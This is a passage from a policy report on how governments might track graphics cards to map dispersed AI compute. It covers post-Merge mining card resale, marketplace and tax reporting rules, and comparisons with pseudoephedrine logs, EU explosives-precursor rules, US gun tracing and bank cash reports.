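The 12% is close to an earlier prediction by Ethan Vera of Luxor, a company that ran an Ethereum mining pool. Vera expected other networks to have room for about 100 trillion guesses per second, or 11%. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* cites Vera's estimate that 20% to 30% of miners had already shut down, but doesn't say what they did with their hardware.

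eBay is the obvious place to look for used mining cards. Tom's Hardware's monthly price survey, *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), counted about 15,300 sales of 38 older and current models in September 2022 and about 18,500 sales in October, excluding the new RTX 4090. Even if every card sold had come from a miner, the two months' sales would equal only 0.2% of a mining fleet of 16.7 million cards.

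Sales sped up after the merge. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* lists about 5,300 sales in the first two weeks of September, or 377 a day. The September total implies about 630 a day for the rest of the month. Miners probably caused part of the increase, but NVIDIA also announced new cards in those weeks, which gave gamers a reason to sell.

The table shows average eBay prices in US dollars from the same surveys.

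| Card | August 2022 | 1–14 September | All of September | October | Sold in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 957 | 897 | 834 | 812 | 1,789 |
| RTX 3080 | 665 | 609 | 585 | 562 | 2,038 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 424 | 390 | 355 | 320 | 1,989 |
| RX 5700 XT | 276 | 218 | 206 | 177 | 741 |

Most of the price drop came before Ethereum stopped mining. The RTX 3090 averaged $2,609 in January 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and had lost 63% of that price by August. Ethereum had announced the merge well ahead, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that some miners sold early while many waited until the end. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a personal blog with its own eBay data, shows the same decline. An investigator who looked only at sales after September 2022 would miss the early sellers.

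Bulk sales are easier to see in China, where they began before the merge. The Block's *Chinese crypto miners are dumping GPUs on secondhand trading site* reports that after the Chinese government cracked down on mining in May 2021, sellers on the second-hand site Xianyu posted photographs of shelves of GPUs, though not all of them said they were miners. Tom's Hardware's *Thousands of Used GPUs Are Flooding China's Second-Hand Market* found 100 RTX 3070s at $400 each and RTX 3060s at $293 with a minimum order of 200. The buyers of such large lots were probably brokers who would split them up and resell the cards.

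By June 2022 some miners were auctioning cards on live video. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523* adds that internet cafés and scalpers were also selling on Xianyu, and that some sellers advertised a low price and then asked for $600 to $750. Counting listings would therefore be a poor way to estimate the number of mining cards, and the listed prices are unreliable.

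A few companies kept their cards and looked for other customers. Kiffer and colleagues report that the large mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE turned their GPUs to AI and other heavy computing, and that other miners rented theirs out through online marketplaces. Hut 8 had spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, which McDonald estimated bought 20,000 to 60,000 cards, at most about 0.4% of the fleet. Such companies are the easiest to follow because they publish accounts, which most miners don't. Many mining machines also needed rebuilding before they could train models, because they connected each card to the computer through a narrow link. That link was enough for mining, which sends very little data over it, but training across several cards sends a great deal.

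That leaves most of the fleet unaccounted for. Some cards went to friends, local buyers and repair shops, and some are probably still in storage. No published count separates these groups, and stored cards do not appear in hashrate data or any sales record.

### What the second sale does to the first record

Suppose a mining company in Ohio bought 300 cards from a distributor in 2021. The distributor's file lists the company's name and warehouse address. In October 2022, the company sold 200 of the cards to a broker, 60 individually on eBay and 40 for cash through local advertisements. The distributor's file doesn't record these sales, so an analyst reading it in 2026 would still place all 300 cards in Ohio.

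The broker's receipt may list only "200 graphics cards, used". eBay has the accounts and delivery addresses of the 60 online buyers, but sellers rarely put a serial number in a listing, so nothing links a buyer to a particular card in the distributor's file. There may be no record of the 40 cash buyers. A board partner would learn about any of these people only if its warranty covered second owners and one of them made a claim.

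Delivery addresses can also be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Should you buy a used graphics card?* advises sellers to look up a buyer's address on a map before shipping, and mentions someone whose parcel went to what turned out to be a storage unit.

The same guide tells buyers to assume that older cards sold online, including the RTX 30 series, are "almost guaranteed to have been used for mining". That is sensible caution for a shopper but too strong as a factual claim. Manufacturers sold about 49 million desktop cards in 2021, while Ethereum miners bought an estimated 14.2 million over a year and a half. Miners' cards may well be overrepresented among those for sale, but a buyer can infer little about a used card's previous owner from its model.

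### The records resale does create

Governments have made online marketplaces identify some of their sellers, mostly to catch thieves and tax evaders. The US INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023, applies to anyone who, within a year, makes at least 200 sales of "new or unused" consumer products on one marketplace and takes in at least $5,000, according to the U.S. Code. Cards that have spent two years mining don't count because they are used, so the Ohio company could have sold all 300 of its cards on eBay without reaching the threshold.

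Once a seller qualifies, the marketplace has ten days to collect the required details and ten more to verify them. If the seller's yearly revenue on the site reaches $20,000, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name and contact details, though people who sell from home can ask it to withhold their street address. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes these duties as a minimum, so a marketplace may also choose to identify other sellers of used goods. But data it collects solely to comply with the Act "may not be used for any other purpose unless required by law", so a government that wanted to use the data to map GPUs would need separate legal authority. The agency did not bring its first case until September 2025, against the shopping site Temu, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act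 Case*.

Tax reports do cover used goods. In the United States, a payment platform must send the IRS a Form 1099-K about a seller only if the seller receives more than $20,000 and has more than 200 transactions. The IRS (2025) confirmed this threshold after Congress restored it. At the October 2022 price, someone could have sold 200 RTX 3080s separately for about $112,000 without triggering a report, and a lot of 100 cards counts as one transaction.

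The European Union's rules, known as DAC7, cover much smaller sellers. Platforms may leave out a person who makes fewer than 30 sales of goods in a year, totalling no more than €2,000, according to *Sellers that do not have reporting obligations under DAC7/MRDP*, from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Someone who sold four graphics cards at €600 each would exceed that limit. The report includes the seller's name, date of birth, address and tax number (Fonoa's *DAC7*) and turnover (Belastingdienst's *DAC7 for sellers*), but it doesn't itemise the goods, so a tax official would see €2,400 from four sales and could not tell what the person had sold. Platforms report only payments they can verify, so a cash sale arranged through a classified advertisement normally goes unreported. The first reports were due in January 2024, too late to capture sales in the autumn of the merge.

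Records required by second-hand dealer laws come closest to identifying individual cards, because the police use them to find stolen goods. California's Business and Professions Code requires dealers to report what they buy, including any serial number and the seller's identity. Japan's Secondhand Articles Dealer Act generally requires dealers to check a seller's identity when they pay ¥10,000 (about $65) or more, and to keep a ledger describing the goods. Both laws apply to people in the business of buying used goods, so they might cover a broker who bought the 200 cards from Ohio, but they would not cover the mining company, which was selling its own equipment.

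| Rule | Threshold | What the record contains | Does it name the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFORM Consumers Act, US | 200 sales of new or unused goods and $5,000 within a year | Seller's name, bank account, tax number, email and phone | No |
| Form 1099-K, US | More than $20,000 and more than 200 transactions a year | Seller's identity and total payments | No |
| DAC7, EU | 30 sales, or more than €2,000, a year | Seller's identity, address, tax number and turnover | No |
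| Dealer law, California | No general minimum price | Identity of the person selling to the dealer, description, serial number | No |
| Dealer law, Japan | Usually ¥10,000 for an identity check | Seller's name, address, age and occupation, description of the goods | Only for some goods, such as cars and watches |

If a serial number in a dealer's report matched one in the Ohio distributor's shipping file, an investigator would know that the card had left the warehouse and on what day the dealer had it. The investigator wouldn't know who owned it next unless the dealer's receipt gave a name.

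### The used market in 2026

Four years after the merge, used card prices on eBay rose 5.7% in the six weeks to late September, with the RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX both up 27% (Murtaza, 2026, *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay*). The cause is a shortage of memory chips, which was also keeping new cards expensive (Bendle, 2026, *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*). The cheapest new RTX 5090 in one US price survey cost $3,999, twice its launch price (Digital Citizen, 2026, *GPU prices keep rising in 2026*).

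*Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (Peachey, 2026) told owners that an old card might now be valuable. Some owners, including former miners, will sell cards they no longer use. Others will keep the card they have because a replacement costs too much. Higher prices could therefore speed up resale or slow it down, and price surveys don't show which. Higher prices also change which sellers get reported. In the European Union, selling a single used RTX 5090 would probably now take a person over the €2,000 reporting limit.

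New products also affect when owners resell their cards. Tom's Hardware reported that eBay sales of the RTX 4070 rose to as many as 60 a day in early December 2024, shortly before NVIDIA launched its RTX 50 series, and suspected that owners were selling to upgrade. Surges like this probably make a list of first buyers less accurate.

### How quickly a list of first buyers goes stale

No good figure exists for the share of cards that change hands each year. The October 2022 eBay count would come to about 220,000 sales over twelve months. Set against well over 100 million cards in use worldwide, that is roughly 0.2%. The true rate must be higher, because the count left out many models and every other way of selling a card. The calculation below therefore uses assumed rates. If a share s of cards leaves its owner each year, then:

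share still with the first known buyer after t years = (1 − s)^t

| Assumed yearly resale rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until half have moved on | List covering the last 5 years of steady sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 13.5 | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 6.6 | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 3.1 | 60% |

The last column is the most relevant to a map of dispersed compute, because the map would combine cards of different ages. At a 10% resale rate, it would still show the right owner for about 78% of its cards.

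Owners also move house or office and take their cards with them. If 8% of owners move and 10% of cards are resold each year, 73% of cards are still with the recorded owner after three years, and 57%, or (0.90 × 0.92)³, are also still at the recorded address.

A single rate also hides errors concentrated among particular buyers. For example, a list might cover 10,000 cards, 1,000 of them bought by one mining company. If that company sells 80% of its cards over the year of the merge and everyone else sells 10%, the list is still right for 8,300 cards. But its largest entry shows 1,000 cards in a warehouse that now has 200, and an inspector looking for big collections would go there first.

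Asking the first buyers whom they sold their cards to would correct part of the list. At a 10% annual resale rate, 27% of cards have been resold after three years. If half of the sellers could name their buyer, the share of cards with a known owner would rise from 73% to at most 86%, and somewhat less in practice because some cards will have been sold twice. The list doesn't show which cards have been resold, so the analyst would have to contact every buyer on it.

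## Purchase logs for cold medicine, explosives ingredients and firearms

Nobody keeps a full list of who first bought each graphics card, but the law requires sellers of some other goods to record their buyers. American pharmacies log sales of a common cold medicine, European suppliers of some explosives ingredients collect statements from business customers, and American gun dealers keep a form on each buyer. These systems have run for years, so their results give some idea of what a similar log for graphics cards could do.

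How well a log works depends partly on the product. The entries in this table are rough, but they show where graphics cards differ.

| | Cold medicine (US) | Explosives ingredients (EU) | Firearms (US) | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Weeks | Until used | Decades | Often five years or more |
| Quantity that worries governments | A few boxes | As much as one person can carry | One | Hundreds or thousands |
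| Lawful buyers | Tens of millions | Mostly businesses and farmers | Tens of millions | Tens of millions |
| Typical price | Under $10 a box | Tens of euros | Hundreds of dollars | About $300 to $4,000 |
| Serial number | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supply from abroad | Traffickers bring in the finished drug | Goods cross EU borders without customs checks | Licensed importers keep records | Factories in Asia make most cards |

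### Cold medicine: one log for many shops

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that small illegal laboratories in the United States also used to make methamphetamine. Congress restricted its sale in 2006. According to *Drug Control* (2013), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the law limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's identity, and record the product, quantity, date, time, and buyer's name and address in a log that the buyer signs.

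The limit rarely affects legitimate customers. An adult taking the usual maximum dose of 240 milligrams a day would need about 37 days to use 9 grams.

Pharmacies could not enforce a monthly limit with paper logs, because each one saw only its own sales, and police had to visit the shops one by one to compare their logs. Many states therefore joined the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared database that the drug's manufacturers pay for. The clerk enters the customer's details before completing the sale. NPLEx adds up what that person has already bought at every participating shop and shows the clerk a warning to stop the sale if it would break the limit. A clerk can override the warning, for example if the customer makes threats.

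In the first seven months of 2012, the 17 states then using NPLEx recorded 18.7 million cold medicine purchases and blocked about 500,000, or 2.6% of attempts. By the time Oregon adopted the system, 37 other states were using it, according to the drug manufacturers' trade association (CHPA, 2021). The 2012 figure works out to 32 million purchases a year, not far below the 45 million graphics cards that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025, so a shared log of graphics card sales would be technically manageable.

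Police can also set an alert for a person's name. A drug task force in Tennessee did this for a suspect and received an email when that person next bought pseudoephedrine. Its officers then found that the buyer had sold the medicine to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi.

The usual way around the database is "smurfing", in which an organiser sends many people to buy the legal maximum and collects the purchases. Recruits have included students, homeless people and pensioners, who could sell a box that cost $7 or less for $30 to $100. Some also use false identity documents. In 2012 police in Tennessee found a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy over 664 grams. NPLEx had blocked only one of their purchases.

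Eight people buying 9 grams a month in their own names could have collected 648 grams in the same period. The group therefore got little extra medicine by using false IDs, unless it needed large amounts at once. The IDs mainly kept its members' names out of the log.

Blocking sales can also make organisers harder to find. Indiana and Tennessee had used databases that recorded purchases over the limit without stopping them, which gave police a list of suspects and grounds for a search warrant. Officers told GAO that investigations took longer after the states switched to NPLEx, because people who would once have exceeded the limit now stayed just under it.

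### Logs, prescriptions and supply from Mexico

The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell sharply after the first restrictions on sales. Police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, counting dump sites and seized equipment as well as working laboratories. Officials credited state and federal sales rules with most of the drop. The number then rose again as smurfing spread and makers learned to produce small batches in a plastic bottle.

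| Laboratory incidents | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 24,000 | About 7,000 | More than 15,000 |
| Kentucky (electronic log from 2008) | 622 | 310 | 1,359 |
| Oklahoma (electronic log from 2006) | 914 | 114 | 880 |
| Tennessee (electronic log from 2006) | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 |

The three states that had used electronic logs the longest all saw faster growth after 2007 than the country as a whole, so these figures give little support to the claim that electronic logs cut production. They also don't show that the logs made the problem worse, since states with a serious problem had the most reason to adopt them early, and the small-batch method was most common in the South and Midwest.

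Oregon went further and required a doctor's prescription from July 2006, as did Mississippi from July 2010. Laboratory incidents fell in both states. Using a statistical model that controlled for differences in policing, population and distance from Mexico, GAO associated Oregon's law with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of incidents. GAO acknowledged that two 2012 studies had reached a different conclusion.

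Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a consulting firm's study funded by a White House drug-policy grant, called the link spurious. Oregon's incidents fell by nearly 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the prescription rule began. From 2005 to 2011, incidents also fell in the states around Oregon, which required no prescription, by between 76% (California) and 94% (Washington). Incidents fell by more than half in most of Mississippi's neighbours between 2009 and 2011, though some of that drop may reflect missing reports, because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011 and police had less reason to report what they found.

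The consultants did no statistical tests, and some of their evidence concerns drug supply and use rather than local production. They pointed out that methamphetamine remained plentiful in both states and that related deaths in Oregon reached a record in 2014. But a prescription rule could close local laboratories without reducing drug use, if users bought from someone else. Missouri may be a more useful comparison, because some towns there required prescriptions and others did not. Incidents rose by nearly 7% across the state from 2010 to 2011 but fell by almost half in the southeast, where most communities had adopted the rule. Prescription rules probably reduced local production in some places, but Oregon's fall is too similar to its neighbours' to credit mainly to its law.

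Mexican suppliers replaced the lost local production. Police in Oregon and Mississippi told the consultants that imports had made up for any decline. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* put seizures of American laboratories at their lowest level in 15 years. It credited the federal sales law with reducing production but added that domestic makers could not match the price and quality of competing supplies. The agency's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* describes Mexican cartels making the drug in their own laboratories and trafficking it into the United States. American pharmacy logs have no effect on Mexican laboratories that get their chemicals elsewhere.

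Both states later dropped the prescription rule. Mississippi instead made its shops join the industry's tracking system, as Citeline's *Pseudoephedrine Tide Turns* reports. Oregon followed on 1 January 2022, after methamphetamine production moved from home laboratories to Mexico, according to Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House*. Oregon's pharmacies must keep the log for at least two years, and police need a subpoena to see it, according to the Oregon Legislature's summary of the bill.

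### A shared limit on graphics cards

The best reason to copy NPLEx is that it would show when several apparently ordinary customers are the same person. Suppose a country linked its computer shops in the same way and allowed each person two high-end graphics cards a year. If someone tried to buy two from each of four sellers, the database would either block the last six cards or record all eight under one person.

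A purchase limit would be much harder to set for GPUs than for decongestants. A normal dose gives a ceiling for decongestants, but a gamer may need one card, an animator four and a university laboratory several dozen. Companies would need an exemption, and someone collecting cards could then buy through a front company, as the Janford defendants allegedly did.

Cards also last, so a patient buyer can build up a collection:

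cards collected = number of buyers × yearly limit × years

With a limit of two cards a year, 227 people could collect 2,270 RTX 4090s in five years. That is about the size at which the US rule of November 2026 begins to require licences for some data centres that serve Chinese companies. The cards can be stockpiled because they remain usable for years, whereas a methamphetamine maker uses up each month's pseudoephedrine and has to send people out to buy more.

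A GPU's high price makes a recruit's fee a smaller share of the total cost, but it also increases the loss if the recruit steals. Paying a recruit $100 to buy a $2,000 card adds only 5% to the cost, while buyers of smurfed pseudoephedrine pay at least four times the shop price. But the organiser has to trust each GPU recruit with $2,000, compared with $7 for a box of pseudoephedrine, or find recruits who can pay first and wait for their money.

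A log that only recorded GPU purchases would be more useful for mapping dispersed compute than one that also blocked purchases over a limit. Police in Indiana and Tennessee lost leads when buyers learned exactly where the limit was, and the same would happen with GPUs. If a university openly bought 12 cards, the log would show them all under one buyer, but a limit of two might lead its staff to buy them under six names.

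The main objection to such a log is how many people it would cover. Nearly every entry would record a person with one gaming card and no connection to AI training. A government would have to collect millions of names and home addresses to find perhaps a few thousand small sites, and it would still miss cards bought abroad. If officials needed a subpoena for each search, as police do in Oregon, they could investigate a suspect but could not map where GPUs are overall.

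### Explosives ingredients: the business buyer's statement

The European Union deals with the large number of innocent buyers by keeping most of them out of the market. Home-made bombs often contain chemicals used in cleaning, farming and industry. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) divides these chemicals into two groups. Members of the public may not buy or possess "restricted" ones, such as nitric acid and hydrogen peroxide, above a set concentration, which is 12% for hydrogen peroxide. A member state may license individuals to buy some stronger products, up to a second limit, after considering their reasons, their storage and any criminal record. The other group, which includes some common solvents and fertilisers, remains on open sale, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases.

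Businesses, other professional users and farmers can still buy restricted chemicals for their work. A seller has to ask a professional customer for:

- proof of identity for the person acting for the business
- the type of business, with its name, address, and VAT or registration number
- the intended use of the chemical

The regulation includes a standard form for this statement. A regular customer needn't complete it for every order, because the seller can rely on a check from the past year unless the new order is significantly different. The seller keeps the information for 18 months and must show it to inspectors on request.

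Sellers must also report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if they refused it. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or combination, won't show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Reports go to a national contact point that is available around the clock. Online marketplaces have to report suspicious transactions too, and sellers must report large thefts and unexplained losses. The regulation creates no shared purchase log like NPLEx, so a buyer who makes small, plausible purchases from several suppliers may not make any of them suspicious.

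It is difficult to tell how well this works. The rules have applied since 1 February 2021, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists 2 February 2026 as the deadline under the article that calls for an evaluation. The Commission does not appear to have published one. The regulation's preamble credits the 2013 version with reducing the threat but calls for stronger controls. The European Commission lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all while the 2013 version was in force. Nobody can count the attacks that version prevented, and a rise in suspicious-transaction reports could mean either that there are more plots or that shops are watching more carefully.

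The statement would be easy to adapt to graphics cards. System integrators and business resellers already have the customer's name, address and tax number, so they would mainly have to add the intended use and the place of installation. A regular customer could renew the statement once a year. Exporters already collect similar statements, but a European-style rule would also cover domestic sales, such as one from a distributor in Birmingham to an engineering firm in Coventry. It would also give sellers somewhere to report suspicious orders. If a property company placed a large order for data-centre GPUs, the reseller would have a day to report it after becoming suspicious.

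But the European rules depend on barring the public from buying the restricted chemicals, and no government is likely to ban gaming cards. If shops could still sell an RTX 5090 to anyone, a business that wanted to avoid the form could send an employee to buy one as a private customer. The warning signs are also weaker. Few people who buy concentrated acid are unable to say why they need it, but wanting four graphics cards to "try out some AI models" is now quite ordinary. And 18 months of records may be enough for a chemical that the buyer soon uses up, but a card bought three years ago could still be running.

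### Firearms: tracing without a register

Guns are more like GPUs than cold medicine is, because they are durable, have serial numbers, and pass from a manufacturer through wholesalers and dealers to an owner who may later resell them. US law requires each licensed business in that chain to keep its own records. A dealer who sells a gun to a member of the public must record the buyer's identity and the gun's details on a form, which normally stays at the shop.

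When police find a pistol at a crime scene, they can send its markings to the National Tracing Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The centre asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the pistol, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer for the buyer's name. ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the centre describes an online tool, NTC Connect, that speeds this up by letting staff search a company's sales by serial number. Large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers can volunteer to use the tool, and the data stay with them.

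The trace usually ends with the first retail buyer. If that person sold the pistol to a neighbour, there may be no licensed business's record of the sale, and detectives have to ask the buyer what happened to the gun. Urgent traces can be very quick. After the 2022 parade shooting in Highland Park, Illinois, ATF (2026) traced the rifle left at the scene to its original buyer, whom investigators had not previously identified, and authorities arrested him within hours.

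ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposal to change the record-keeping rules, gives enough figures to calculate how often tracing works.

| Fiscal year | Traces or requests | Traces that identified a buyer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 350,063 | 210,312 | 60% |
| 2024 | 614,995 | 464,325 | 76% |
| 2025 | 654,879 | 477,401 | 73% |

The 2025 total comes from ATF's *Fact Sheet* of annual statistics and counts requests received, so that percentage is less exact. Few traces fail because a dealer destroyed old records. In 2021 the rules still let dealers destroy records more than 20 years old, but ATF closed only 0.26% of that year's traces for that reason. Other traces fail because the serial number was ground off, the gun was described incorrectly, or a record is missing.

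ATF also measures "time to crime", the time between a gun's last known sale and the day police recover it. For guns traced from 2017 to 2021, the median was about three and a half years (1,293 days). The share recovered within a year of sale rose from 19.3% in 2017 to 32.3% in 2021. The average is much longer than the median because a minority of guns are very old, and ATF put it at 7.14 years nationally for 2024. A short time to crime suggests that someone may have bought the gun for a criminal. If the time is long, the first buyer may have sold the gun years earlier and be of little help to investigators.

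### The ban on a central register

Congress deliberately kept gun sales records scattered. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) describes four laws that prevent a national register of most guns. One, from 1986, forbids new regulations that would move dealers' records to a government facility or create any system for registering guns, owners or sales. Another bars ATF from spending money to centralise dealers' records. The other two stop the government from turning background checks into a register and require the FBI to destroy identifying details within 24 hours of approving a buyer.

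ATF does keep a central register of machine guns, silencers and a few other types of weapon. Dealers who close without a successor must also send their records to the tracing centre. In June 2025 the centre held about 1.3 billion scanned images and was receiving 6.8 million more records a month. Staff can find an image by serial number but not by the owner's name.

Senator Cornyn (2026) called an earlier collection of about 921 million such records a "digital, searchable registry", which is an overstatement if he meant that officials can look up a person's guns by name. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because software can now read scanned forms cheaply, and the main barriers to a name search are a legal rule and the way ATF has chosen to store the files. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) found that ATF had not always complied with the ban on centralising records, but cleared the system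 that held the scanned images.

In May 2026 ATF proposed to let dealers destroy most sales records after 20 or 30 years and to limit how long it keeps the records of closed dealers. It argued that old records help with a shrinking share of traces and that older guns are more likely to have changed hands. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, replied that the change would still affect a large number of traces, about 50,000 a year. The text of ATF's proposal supports that figure, with 50,972 successful traces in 2025 that used records over 20 years old. A table gives only 24,885 for that year, but the text implies exactly that number for the first half of 2026, so ATF probably put it in the wrong row. The dispute came up at a House committee hearing in November, which Knighton (2026) covered for a gun-rights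 website in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*.

### Tracing a sample of cards

Graphics cards go out of use much sooner than guns, so their sellers could delete records after perhaps ten years and lose little. The bigger change would be requiring sellers to record the serial number and the buyer together, which gun dealers have to do and many computer shops don't. If governments required this for expensive cards, an investigator who found an RTX 5090 in a smuggler's warehouse could probably trace it to its first known buyer much more often than today.

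Such a system could also produce statistics without a central register. A government could draw 1,000 serial numbers at random from board partners' shipping files and ask each seller in turn where those cards went. If 750 traces reached a buyer and 150 of those buyers were companies, companies would make up 20% of the known buyers, with a sampling error of about three percentage points. The 250 failed traces would add much more uncertainty, because the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 15%, if none of those cards went to companies, to 40%, if all of them did. Officials would still learn something about the whole market while collecting at most 750 buyers' names.

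Even with better records, a trace has to start from a known serial number, so it can't search for hidden collections of cards. A random sample of cards can show roughly how many go to companies, but it will miss most individual sites. If a group bought 100 cards out of a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

The success rate for guns would also be hard to match at first. Gun dealers need a federal licence and can lose it, yet their records still contain many mistakes. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses in fiscal 2025 and found no violations in 54% of them. The violations in the rest included 40,763 failures to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns coming in and going out, though a few careless dealers may account for many of these. A graphics card seller needs no such licence, and a card ordered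 from a foreign website may have no domestic seller.

### Reports of multiple purchases

American gun dealers must tell ATF, without waiting for a trace, when one customer buys at least two handguns from them in any span of five business days. They must also report multiple sales of certain rifles. ATF compares these reports with later traces to look for straw purchasers, people who buy guns on someone else's behalf. A buyer who appears in several reports and whose guns keep turning up at crime scenes is an obvious lead.

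Dealers sometimes notice a pattern before anyone recovers a gun. In an Atlanta case, one became suspicious of young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk and reported them. ATF's traces led it to other dealers who had sold the same kinds of gun and to more straw purchasers. By the time about 116 guns had been traced, prosecutors had charged nine people in connection with a group that smuggled weapons to a Mexican cartel.

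This kind of report may be the best part of the firearms system to copy for graphics cards. A seller could notify a government office whenever one customer bought, say, five or more high-end cards within a month. Most gamers would never appear in the reports. Many of the buyers would be innocent companies and universities, which would be a nuisance for police looking for traffickers but useful for mapping where the cards are, since a map should include legitimate sites too. The reports would also arrive soon after the sale, while a trace may begin years later.

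However, buyers could avoid the report by splitting an order between sellers. If 60 sites each bought eight cards from one seller, and another 40 each bought four cards from each of two sellers, the reports would cover 480 of the 800 cards. Some of those 40 sites might have split their orders only because stock was short. Gun dealers' reports have the same gap, and dealers don't always file them. ATF's inspectors found 6,608 failures to report multiple handgun sales in fiscal 2025.

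Combining the sellers' records, as NPLEx does, would reveal the split orders. It would also require every seller to report its smaller sales, because nobody can tell that a four-card sale is half of an eight-card purchase until the sale of the other four is recorded. The office would then have to keep the names of people who bought a single card, at least until the end of the month.

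## Bank cash reports and the problem of split purchases

American banks have reported large cash transactions to the government since the 1970s. These reports are similar to gun dealers' reports of multiple handgun sales, but there are far more of them. Banks and other financial businesses filed 20.5 million in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects them. People can avoid a report by splitting their cash into smaller amounts, and GPU buyers could split their orders in the same way.

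### More than $10,000 in a day

A bank, casino or money services business (such as a cheque casher or money-transfer shop) must file a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report gives the names, addresses and taxpayer numbers of the person who made the transaction and the person or company they were acting for. Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880.

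Since 1987 institutions have also had to add up smaller transactions. When a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in the morning and her manager deposits $5,000 at another branch that afternoon, the bank has to report the $11,000 if it knows both deposits were for the restaurant. It adds deposits and withdrawals separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal wouldn't need a report. Neither would deposits of $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday. The bank also leaves out whatever the restaurant deposits at other banks, because it can't see those accounts.

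Banks can exempt some customers whose large cash transactions are routine. Other banks, government bodies and companies listed on the main stock exchanges qualify. An unlisted business can qualify too, unless more than half its revenue comes from activities such as gambling, money transmission or selling cars. The bank has to check every year that the unlisted business still qualifies. Larger banks told GAO that they made little use of exemptions because filing the reports was cheaper and less risky.

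A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement, while a currency transaction report about a busy restaurant means only that the restaurant handles a lot of cash. A bank generally has to file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It must explain in writing what looked wrong, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, less than a quarter of the number of currency transaction reports.

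### Splitting lawful money

In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf arrived at a casino in Reno, Nevada, with $100,000 in cash to pay off part of a gambling debt. Staff told him they would have to report the cash but could take a cashier's cheque without a report, and they lent him a limousine. He rode from bank to bank, buying cheques for less than $10,000 each, so no bank received enough cash to have to report it.

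A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors still have to show that a defendant knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but not that the money came from a crime.

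The argument for punishing people who split deposits of lawful money is that lawful and criminal cash look the same at the counter. If police had to prove that the money was criminal before they could object to the splitting, they would first have to solve the crime that the report was meant to help them find. But the person may have harmed nobody and had an innocent reason. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, said her mother had told her that smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. The New York Times reported in October 2014 that the IRS, the US tax agency, had taken about $33,000 from her account in 2013 without charging her with anything.

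The IRS could do this through civil forfeiture, which lets the government seize property without convicting its owner. In 2017 Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about 91% of the structuring seizures it sampled involved lawful money. By then the IRS had returned Hinders's money and said it would stop such seizures except in unusual cases. Congress passed a similar limit in 2019, so the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it has probable cause to believe the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime. The owner can also get a prompt court hearing. The limit applies only to seizures by the IRS, and splitting lawful cash to avoid a report is still an offence.

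Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a cash report, in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Some of these customers probably just wanted privacy. Bank staff told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or split it, and that the bank then has to file a suspicious activity report, which contains more about them than the cash report would have. In October 2025, FinCEN told institutions that a transaction close to $10,000 isn't by itself a reason to file a suspicious activity report.

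### How many reports anyone reads

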